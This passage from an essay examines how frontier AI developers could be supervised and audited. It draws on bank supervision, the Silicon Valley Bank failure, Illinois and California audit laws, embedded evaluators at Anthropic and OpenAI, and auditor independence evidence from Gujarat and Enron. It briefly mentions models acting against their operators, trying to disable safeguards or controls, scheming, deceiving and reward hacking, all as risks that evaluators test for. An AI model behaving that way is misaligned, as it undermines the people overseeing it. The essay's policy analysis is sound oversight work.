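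The full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, accepts supervision only if no other approach can do the job, the goal outweighs the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision can achieve that goal. Wills thinks frontier AI meets these conditions but lists several ways supervision could go wrong. Officials might treat companies arbitrarily, or defer to firms that could later hire them for far more money. Companies may not know what they must do to comply, and hackers would have a good reason to attack the supervisor.

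Nuclear power and banking offer two models. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear plant. They have offices on site, can go almost anywhere an employee can, and normally leave within seven years so that they don't become too close to the staff. Each of the largest banks has its own team of examiners, who monitor it continuously. Some private evaluators now have staff working inside AI companies too, but on terms the companies agreed to.

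Banking is probably a better comparison for AI than nuclear power. A reactor changes little from month to month, so an inspector can check a pump against its approved design, whereas a bank can change quickly and outsiders have trouble judging what its assets are worth. Tarullo explains in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026) that nobody can measure a bank's risk of failure directly. Regulators therefore set limits on indirect measures such as capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, and supervisors look for dangers that those measures miss. An AI supervisor would have a harder job, because AI law has no equivalent of a minimum capital requirement to start from.

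Bank supervision also shows why moderate powers matter. Under the national banking law of 1863, federal examiners could have a bank closed if it broke certain rules, but they had few milder remedies. Closing a bank over a small breach would have hurt its borrowers, so officials often took no action. Congress later added cease-and-desist orders and fines. An AI supervisor that could only shut a developer down would probably hesitate in the same way.

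### What bank examiners ask about AI

Government examiners already supervise some companies that use AI, including banks. *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report carried by The Daily Record in June 2026, described what two US regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Reserve, had begun asking banks about AI. The report relied on three unnamed people who knew about the discussions, one of whom said AI now comes up in every examination.

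Examiners want banks to map where they use AI in higher-risk work, such as lending, checking customers' identities and screening for sanctions. They ask whether a tool can reach or infer data it isn't supposed to have. They also ask whether the bank has a "kill switch", who has the authority to use it, and how using it would affect the bank's work. A bank that buys AI from another company has to explain how it holds the vendor and its subcontractors to the bank's own standards, and how it would stop using the vendor if the vendor's system were breached.

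A bank that can't answer these practical questions learns what it still needs to find out. For now, the examiners are mostly gathering information and haven't written rules specifically for AI. They rely on existing approaches to consumer protection, outside vendors and "model risk", the danger that a bank makes bad decisions because its models are wrong.

U.S. bank regulators updated their guidance on model risk in April 2026, but Tolomia (2026) reports in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* that it leaves out generative AI and AI agents. The agencies also said they wouldn't criticise a bank for not following the guidance. Meanwhile, JPMorgan Chase planned to deploy agents that could work for hours without human intervention. Examiners can ask about such agents, but they have no detailed standard for judging a bank's answers.

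The bank's answers also cover only its own part of the work. An examiner can learn who is able to switch off a lending assistant, but much less about how the developer tested the underlying model.

### What supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in March 2023 suggests that access to a company's information is not enough. Tarullo, a Harvard law professor who oversaw bank regulation at the Federal Reserve until 2017, reconstructs the case from official reviews and the supervisory records that the Fed released.

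SVB had quadrupled in size in a few years, and its borrowers and depositors were mainly technology companies and start-ups. Uninsured deposits made up 94% of its total deposits, compared with about 45% for the industry as a whole, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank had put much of that money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. It gave up its protection against rising rates and had no chief risk officer for most of the year before it failed.

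Silicon Valley Bank's capital looked healthy despite losses on its bonds, because the rules let a bank of its size leave those losses out of its regulatory capital unless it sold the bonds. At the end of 2022, the bank reported $15 billion of equity, but at market prices its equity was about minus $3 billion.

Supervisors could see much of this. They concentrated on how SVB managed the risk of running short of cash (liquidity risk) and paid too little attention to how much cash it could raise. In July 2022 the bank fell short of a required 30-day cash buffer. Supervisors seem to have accepted management's explanation that the shortfall was "operational" and not "real", and took no action. When SVB's models gave unfavourable results, the bank changed the models' assumptions instead of its practices. Supervisors found out but didn't respond quickly or forcefully.

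On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. Regulators closed it that morning.

Parts of this would transfer easily to AI. A supervisor could read a developer's safety procedures carefully and still miss that the developer's model had become dangerous. A developer that got a bad test result could revise the threshold and present the change as an improvement in method. The supervisor would then need the expertise to see what had happened and the courage to say so.

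SVB's collapse doesn't prove that supervision generally fails. Tarullo points out that the public sees how supervisors handled a bank only after it collapses, when every earlier decision looks worse, and that nobody counts the banks that supervisors saved. The reviews don't show how often a junior examiner raised the right concern and lost the argument. Broader studies suggest that supervision has, on the whole, made banks safer. But three of the country's 30 largest banks failed within a few months, so supervisors evidently missed some serious weaknesses.

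Tarullo also argues that such failures will probably recur, even under officials who want strong supervision. Senior officials can't easily check an examiner's judgement, for the same reason that outsiders can't easily judge a bank, so they standardise the work. This gives examiners an incentive to follow the programme and document procedures, which discourages the independent judgement they are there to provide. Supervision can then annoy banks and still miss the main danger.

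This is a serious problem for Wills's proposal, though not a fatal one. A law could require supervisors to respond within a fixed time to a few warning signs, such as a developer changing a threshold after its model exceeded it. The number of such rules would have to stay small, because too many would recreate the checklist. The alternative is to leave the developer's own judgement unchecked, and SVB's management did even worse than its supervisors.

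### Models that stay inside the company

Many of the arrangements for informing governments about a model take effect only when its developer prepares to release it. By then, the developer may have used the model for months to write code, run experiments or help train its successor. During that time, someone could steal the weights, or the model could act against its operators' wishes. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, for example, began during one of OpenAI's own tests.

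| Source of information | When it starts | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| California's public model report | At or before release | Not covered |
| California's summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on the company's own schedule | Covered, for large developers |
| California's incident reports | When the developer discovers an incident | Covered, if the incident meets the definition |
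| June 2026 federal order | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Only if the developer volunteers |
| OpenAI's proposed CAISI evaluation | Before public release | Not covered |
| Supervision as Wills proposes it | When training exceeds a threshold | Covered |

California has gone further than most jurisdictions. A large developer must cover internal use of its models in its framework and send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from that use. These summaries are the closest thing American officials have to a regular view of unreleased models. However, the company writes them from its own assessments and can propose a different reasonable schedule for sending them, and the act gives the office no inspectors to check them.

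Officials may not know how capable a company's best model is, how many copies are running, what systems those copies can reach or how much of the work on the next model the copies are doing. OpenAI's proposal would partly address this by having certified assessors visit regularly, examine highly capable internal deployments and report to CAISI. Wills would let supervisors watch for unannounced gains in capability and monitor how a company uses its own AI tools.

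A reporting duty that starts at release can also reward companies for delays that leave some risks in place. If the developer in the hacking example postpones its launch but lets all its engineers use the model, it also postpones the public report and any CAISI test. The delay protects the public from customers who would misuse the model, but it does not reduce the risk of theft or loss of control inside the company. A law could address this by starting the duty when employees begin using a model widely, whether or not the company plans to sell it.

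## Outside auditors and who appoints them

An outside auditor with enough access can examine a model while only the developer's own staff are using it, months before any public report is due. Few auditors have had that access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and on products anyone can use. When a developer shares more, it usually does so under a private contract, which lets the developer influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor may publish.

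Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, California has passed two laws on who may work as an AI auditor, and six developers promised in the White House accord to hire outside auditors or evaluators. These arrangements differ in who can choose the auditor, pay for the work, license the firm and end the relationship. A developer that holds all of these powers can penalize an auditor for unfavorable findings.

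### How an audit runs

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to work from information that the public can't see. They also want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, because a model can do well in a test while the company guards the model's weights carelessly. In the hacking example, where a model succeeded in three of ten attempts and the threshold was half, a narrow audit would check only whether the score was below the threshold. Their audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft and tampering, and social effects such as addiction to AI, which is a much broader range than the catastrophic risks in the state laws.

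The auditor then needs access to the model, the staff, training records, minutes of safety meetings and figures on how the company uses its computing power. Developers worry about leaks, so a company might let only part of the audit team read the most sensitive documents, on its premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise material too sensitive to share directly.

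With that access, an auditor of the hacking test could read the logs of all ten attempts, interview the risk manager who wanted forty more, and run the extra attempts. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of only confirming the company's, because otherwise a company could design an easy test and hire someone to certify that it ran the test correctly.

An outside review can rely mostly on documents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. METR's evidence included a version of the report with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR could use this material to test Anthropic's reasoning, but much of it came from Anthropic.

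The company should be able to correct factual errors before the auditor settles on a finding, but not to negotiate the conclusion. The finding should state when it stops being valid. An auditor might confirm that a model was below the hacking threshold in March, but the developer could give it better tools in April. Brundage and colleagues want such a finding to lapse automatically. They propose periodic checks of slow-changing matters such as safety culture, new reviews after major releases or incidents, and automated monitoring of things that change daily.

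The audit report sets out the scope, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations, and how much confidence the reader should have. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full version to the board and executives, and in some cases to a regulator. Everyone else would get a summary or a redacted copy.

### What a redaction can remove

Redaction can leave readers with a conclusion they have little means of checking. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

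Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The reason is plausible here, since a detailed account of how one company speeds up AI research would help its rivals. Removing that information also means the public has to trust METR on the points where METR relied most on what it saw inside the company.

METR had negotiated permission to disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

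Redactions mattered much less in an earlier exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks of AI agents that developers use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. METR states that no company redacted anything important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The subject probably explains some of the difference, because competitors learn less from evidence about misbehaving agents than from evidence about faster research.

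Readers can see from METR's disclosures that something is missing, but only someone with the full report, such as the regulator in Khan's proposal, could judge whether a redaction was justified.

### How much an audit can establish

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can support. A higher level means that the auditor took less on trust, not that the company is safer, since even an excellent audit could show that a company is reckless.

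| Level | What the auditor can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies more heavily on what the company provides, and mainly describes particular systems | The best current practice; proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on company statements and assesses company-wide risk | Proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
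| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

At AAL-1, an auditor of the hacking test might accept the developer's statement that it made only ten attempts. At AAL-2, the auditor might search the developer's records for other attempts and ask staff about them. The auditor would need AAL-4 to rule out that the developer had made a hundred attempts and hidden the ninety worst.

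The two higher levels are unavailable for technical and organisational reasons, and Brundage and colleagues call for research and trial audits to develop them. Until those levels are available, an audit can catch carelessness and many misleading claims, but a developer determined to deceive its auditor may succeed.

Brundage and colleagues argue for private auditors partly because publishing information has limits. Much of what matters is legitimately confidential, and even a full set of test records would mean little to most readers. They also argue that companies shouldn't be trusted to check themselves, given how that has gone in other industries, and they doubt that government alone would have enough experts or keep pace with the technology.

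Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" to oversee private auditors, modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, use standard contract terms that make it harder for companies to shop for a friendly auditor, and wait before moving to or from jobs in the industry. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

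The authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all assess frontier developers and could gain work and influence if auditing became normal. The paper states that most of its authors don't necessarily endorse every claim in it. The argument about confidential information holds whoever makes it, but the argument against relying on officials is more open to dispute. As Khan argued about OpenAI's proposal, there are so few developers that officials could perhaps assess them directly.

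### Illinois requires the audit

The Illinois General Assembly's act requires a large frontier developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's section on frameworks and transparency. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, if that is later. The section requires the company to follow its own framework, report on new models, summarise the risks of internal use and avoid materially misleading statements. The duty to report safety incidents is in another section, so the yearly audit doesn't have to cover it. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes the audit more broadly, as a check on the act's obligations in general.

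The developer chooses the auditor, without needing the state's approval, and pays for the audit. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the payment or its size depend on the result. The auditor must be competent and have experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the company published under the act. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises, and it can ban copying and restrict note-taking. These precautions make sense for protecting model secrets, but they could slow down an auditor who needs to compare hundreds of test logs.

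The auditor's report must state whether the company substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, name the people involved and include the lead auditor's signature. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

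Those officials can ask for access to the report, but the act again lets the company redact it. The act gives officials no general right to demand an unredacted copy. Legislators evidently expected that officials might receive unredacted copies, because the act exempts any they hold from public records requests. The company must keep the full version for as long as the model is in use plus five years, so it would be available as evidence if a court ordered the company to produce it.

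If the developer's framework didn't say how many attempts the hacking test needed, an Illinois auditor would not count running only ten as a breach. But the auditor's report must also contain a "detailed assessment" of internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for compliance have real power. The auditor could report there that the chief executive overruled the risk manager based on only ten attempts. This assessment is probably the most valuable part of the Illinois audit, because it lets an auditor criticise a process that broke no rule.

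Illinois bars a developer from paying an auditor less for a critical report, but its audit provisions don't prevent the developer from hiring someone else the following year. An auditor that wants to keep a large client therefore still has a reason to soften its criticism. The law could reduce this pressure by fixing the appointment for several years or requiring the company to tell the attorney general why it changed auditors, but it currently does neither.

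### California lists the auditors

California has done almost the reverse. Its two laws of 9 September 2026 regulate auditors but don't require any frontier developer to hire one.

SB 813 has the state's Government Operations Agency designate "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks and choosing how to assess them. By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish application requirements, criteria for approval, and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Applicants must explain the tests and methods they plan to use. The grounds the agency must consider for removing an IVO include conflicts of interest, misrepresentation, missing records and poor cybersecurity.

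Some accounts of SB 813 describe an earlier version of the bill rather than the enacted law. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) says it creates a California AI Standards and Safety Commission, but the enacted text on the same page contains no commission. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists the bill's successive versions. In an early version, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. A later version, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, would have created the commission. The legislature then gave the work to the existing agency.

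The enacted scheme is voluntary, so a company can develop and use AI in California without hiring an IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework". An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses if the fee doesn't depend on the result.

Each IVO must report once a year to the agency and the legislature on its standards, methods, funding and governance. It doesn't have to send them its findings about particular companies, so California may learn very little about what IVOs discover.

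The second law, AB 1405, covers a wider group of auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), it creates a public registry and, from 1 January 2029, bans anyone not on it from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit". A covered audit is an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A voluntary test of whether a model deceives its users would probably fall outside the definition.

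To register, an auditor supplies contact details, certifications, a short description of its services and the procedures it follows. The state adds a notice that it isn't endorsing any auditor. AB 1405 requires audit teams to have the necessary expertise, but the state doesn't check for it before registering an auditor. The agency can investigate complaints and remove a violator after giving it a chance to correct the problem.

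AB 1405 has more detailed independence rules than Illinois does. A registered auditor can't audit its own work, such as a safety test it designed for the company. Someone who had significant responsibility for the subject of an audit while working for the company must wait 12 months before auditing it. Auditors can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit.

The legislature weakened the last rule before passing the law. According to CalMatters' record, an earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the company within 12 months of completing the audit. The final version lets them start negotiating for one as soon as the audit is finished. The prospect of a well-paid job could influence an audit just as easily as an actual offer. However, a longer ban might have discouraged skilled people from becoming auditors, which is a real drawback when there are so few of them.

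AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence and reporting rules if they follow their own profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them. Accountants have long experience of staying formally independent from clients, but much less of judging whether someone could trick a model into helping with a cyberattack.

AB 1405 requires auditors to give their reports to the company. The reports must disclose what the auditor couldn't examine, which is helpful, but no one has to publish them. California therefore controls who does audits without requiring an audit or a public report, while Illinois requires both but has little control over who does the work. A state that adopted both states' rules would have a fairly complete system.

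### Licences and regulatory markets

The draft Great American AI Act would create a federal licence for auditors, which could spare them from qualifying separately in each state. Withdrawing the licence would stop a bad auditor from working anywhere in the country. Federal officials could also use that power to exclude an auditor they found inconvenient, so the licensing body's independence would matter as much as the auditors'.

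Federal rules could replace the Illinois audit in practice, because Illinois lets a developer comply instead with a federal regime that state officials have designated as equivalent. Morrison Foerster points out that the federal regime must also require independent audits, a condition that California and New York don't impose. A federal regime without such audits therefore can't replace the Illinois audit unless Congress overrides the state law.

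Hadfield and Clark's proposal for regulatory markets goes further than licensing auditors. An auditor checks a company against rules that someone else wrote. A private regulator would write the detailed rules and enforce them as well:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a limit on how often people can get a model to help with a serious crime.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve this.
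3. Each developer must buy regulatory services from one of them, but can choose which.
4. The private regulator sets technical requirements for its clients and checks that they comply.
5. The government monitors the private regulators and can withdraw their licences if they fail to deliver the outcome.

This system is attractive because elected representatives would decide how much risk is acceptable, while specialists competed to find good ways to stay within the limit. A private regulator that invented a cheaper and more accurate test would win clients. Private regulators could also pay salaries that a government agency can't match. Hadfield and Clark present this system as a way around officials' lack of technical knowledge and the lack of public accountability when companies regulate themselves.

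The first step is the hardest. A government can count how often testers get past a model's safeguards, but it can't observe the yearly chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, or reliably estimate it from test scores. Without a measurable outcome, the government would have to judge private regulators by their methods, which would require much of the expertise it had hoped to get from them.

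Dean Ball, who co-wrote the argument for regulating companies instead of models, proposes voluntary certification in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Government would authorise and oversee private certifying bodies, and developers could choose to be certified by one. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models.

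A developer that fears a ruinous lawsuit might voluntarily accept demanding standards if certification gave it legal protection. But someone injured by a misused model could then lose the right to compensation from the developer because a private body had approved the company. The developer would also get the same protection from a lenient certifier as from a strict one, and the lenient one would cost less to satisfy.

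California considered a milder bargain in the early version of SB 813, which would have given certified developers a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care in lawsuits over injury or property damage. A court would have assumed that the developer had been careful unless the injured person proved otherwise. The enacted version makes an audit carried out under the agency's standards relevant to a lawsuit but not conclusive.

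The final wording protects injured people better but gives companies less reason to hire an IVO. Companies may still hire one to reassure customers or insurers. Judges could also give an audit more weight than the law requires, as they did with employers' antidiscrimination policies.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until the laws take effect, the closest outside scrutiny comes from agreements between companies and evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff have this access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require what it describes as narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

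These "embedded" evaluators can learn things that evaluators given only the finished model can't. They can watch training, follow decisions as managers make them and ask an engineer why a test was dropped from the schedule. In the hacking example, an embedded evaluator might hear the risk manager object before the release, while there was still time to run the extra attempts, but couldn't order the company to run them.

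Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners who work inside large banks. The daily work is similar, but a bank can't dismiss its government examiners, and they can use the state's powers to make it change. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes this objection and argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

Gyges also doubts METR's independence, and quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to decline the work if it were held to the standards for financial auditors.

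The point about authority is correct. The warning about independence is fair, but METR's later conduct counts somewhat against it. An evaluator eager to please Anthropic would hardly have opened its October assessment by telling readers that the company had removed most of the best evidence. METR couldn't, however, make Anthropic publish more.

Anthropic also hired the consulting firm Accenture to test models and safeguards and check for misalignment. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work.

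Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators that own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture, even though it says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it benefits when its customers trust the models it tests. A firm of its size can survive losing one client more easily than a small nonprofit can, but losing a billion-dollar programme would still be a large loss.

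On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. The company also set out procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and waiting periods between jobs.

These audits cover less than employee-like access would allow. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site project in which Transluce staff will review how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the scoring instead of doing the task). The review is a useful second check on OpenAI's methods, but it doesn't cover whether managers act on the results.

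Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether training encourages this. They will also look for such attempts in models that OpenAI uses internally.

Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This "meta-transparency" resembles METR's right to disclose redactions. Without it, a reader could mistake a narrow project for a general finding of safety. Apollo had also worked with OpenAI before, including on research that stress-tested OpenAI's training against scheming. That experience will help Apollo find problems, but a registered auditor in California would have to show that it wasn't evaluating its own earlier work.

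OpenAI says the agreements meet its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise on 12 September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Mowshowitz is right that they fall short, though a pilot could grow into something broader. The power to ask for a delay also deserves watching, because although it can protect the public while the company fixes a serious flaw, the company could also use it mainly to protect itself by postponing a report until after a product launch.

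### Who can end the relationship

| Arrangement | Chooses the auditor | Pays | Licenses or lists auditors | Can remove the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | Developer | Developer | Nobody | Developer |
| California's IVOs and registered auditors | Company that wants an audit | Usually that company | State agency | Company; the agency can remove it from the list |
| Licensed private regulators (Hadfield and Clark) | Developer, from those with a licence | Developer | Government | Developer can switch; government can revoke the licence |
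| Embedded evaluators | Developer, by agreement | Varies; Anthropic pays Accenture | Nobody | Developer, subject to the contract |

The developer has most of the say in choosing its auditor in every arrangement. Government licensing lets officials remove an auditor who is incompetent or too lenient, but it doesn't protect one who loses a client for being strict. That would require rules on dismissal or a different source of funding. A state could, for example, collect a fee from each developer and assign auditors itself. Developers would still pay for the audits, but they couldn't reward a favourable report with another contract.

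If the state assigned auditors, officials might choose a firm because it was politically convenient or had always done the work, and a developer would have little recourse against an auditor who didn't understand its systems. As a compromise, the developer could choose an auditor from a short list but would have to keep it for a fixed number of years unless an official approved a change.

### Objections and replies

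If companies can choose among several verifiers, they may choose the most lenient one. The others would then have to lower their standards or lose business. Experiments on how auditors are paid in other industries give this worry some support. Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would revoke the licence of a private regulator that delivered poor results, and Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that make shopping around harder.

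These replies are convincing where bad results appear quickly. If a lenient verifier approved chatbots that often gave dangerous medical advice, complaints would soon expose it. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier and a strict one could both have perfect records for years. A licensing body would have to repeat a sample of audits itself to tell them apart. That takes expertise, but much less than auditing every company.

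A second difficulty is that few people can do the work. METR appears on both Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists, and Apollo's whole project at OpenAI involves six people. Strict independence rules shrink the group further, because the people who best understand how a frontier developer operates have often worked for one or want to.

Brundage and colleagues would accredit auditors in different specialities and let small firms form consortia, so that an expert in cyberattacks could work with an expert in company governance. The money from Anthropic and Accenture should also pay for training more people. Because there are so few frontier developers, a country needs only a handful of excellent audit teams a year, compared with the thousands it needs for company accounts. The shortage therefore justifies starting with narrow audits in Illinois, but not postponing audits indefinitely.

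The lack of an agreed standard is harder to solve. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but the existing ones were written for other subjects and don't specify how many hacking attempts are enough. AB 1405 requires industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

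One way to audit a company without first agreeing on an industry-wide standard is to test the company's own claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. For example, if a developer claims that its monitoring would catch a model trying to disable its safeguards, an evaluator can test the monitoring by having a model try to disable them.

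Auditors can start checking developers' own claims immediately, and these checks penalise exaggeration. They are much less effective against a company that claims very little. If a developer promises only to "consider" the risk of cyberattacks, auditors could easily verify that promise but would struggle to criticise it. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by listing questions every developer must answer, such as how likely its tests are to miss a dangerous ability, and leaving each developer to defend its own answers.

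SB 813 takes a slower approach, having the state convene working groups of AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies to help identify standards. The engineers will know which tests are practical, but their employers will have to meet the standards they help write. If the companies supply most of the expertise, the standards may resemble their existing practices, and an auditor who applied them faithfully would find few problems.

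## Independence of auditors and regulators: evidence from other industries

Frontier developers choose most of their own auditors and evaluators and can usually replace them. It seems obvious that this would make the resulting reports less honest, but good evidence is rare because outsiders seldom know what an honest report would have contained. The best evidence comes from factories in western India.

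### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and reported to the state's pollution regulator.

The scheme had safeguards that the Illinois AI law lacks. The regulator certified audit teams and reassessed them every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for filing inaccurate reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, less than the cost of taking the measurements properly at most plants.

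Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. The sample was 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random 240 plants stayed in the old system. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
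2. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Technicians from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

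Near the end, the technicians also measured pollution at some plants in the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with actual pollution levels. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors in the old system reported that 93% of plants met the limit, with 73% in a narrow range just below it. The technicians found that 59% of plants exceeded it.

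Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once. The same firm reported more violations at plants the researchers had assigned to it than at plants that had hired it, so the false reports were not only the work of a few dishonest firms.

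Plants also polluted less once their auditors became more truthful. Six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator was much more likely to penalize severe violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where pollution was only slightly over.

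The evidence on false reports is very strong, because plants were assigned to the systems at random. The effect on pollution is less certain. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of it, and when the researchers capped the highest readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they believe the extreme readings were genuine.

The experiment also can't show which of the four changes mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay helped. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay would have done much by itself, since an auditor whom nobody checks can take the extra money without reporting more accurately. They cite research on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

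### Enron and the client's other business

An auditor that also sells a client other services may lose both sources of income if it upsets the client's managers. Enron, a Texas energy company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 after using off-the-books partnerships to hide debt and inflate its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. In early 2001, Andersen took one of its accounting specialists off Enron matters after Enron complained about his objections.

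One collapse isn't enough to show that consulting fees caused Arthur Andersen's failure, but Congress acted on the conflict of interest. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also made a committee of the company's board, instead of its managers, responsible for hiring the auditor.

The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that registers auditors, inspects their work and can fine them. Its inspections serve as a check on auditors, as the repeat measurements did in Gujarat. In nearly half of the audits reviewed in 2023, inspectors found that the auditor had too little evidence for at least part of its opinion. The board picks many audits because they are risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower.

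The act Congress passed still lets a company choose and pay its auditor. Duflo and colleagues recount that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, supported making companies change auditors periodically, but the act didn't require it. In 2013 the researchers knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

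### Boeing employees who represented the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated some of its certification work to manufacturers' employees. For the 737 MAX, Boeing selected the employees to act for the FAA, and they reported to Boeing managers. An engineer who found a problem while acting for the FAA could therefore delay a product that their own manager had promised to deliver.

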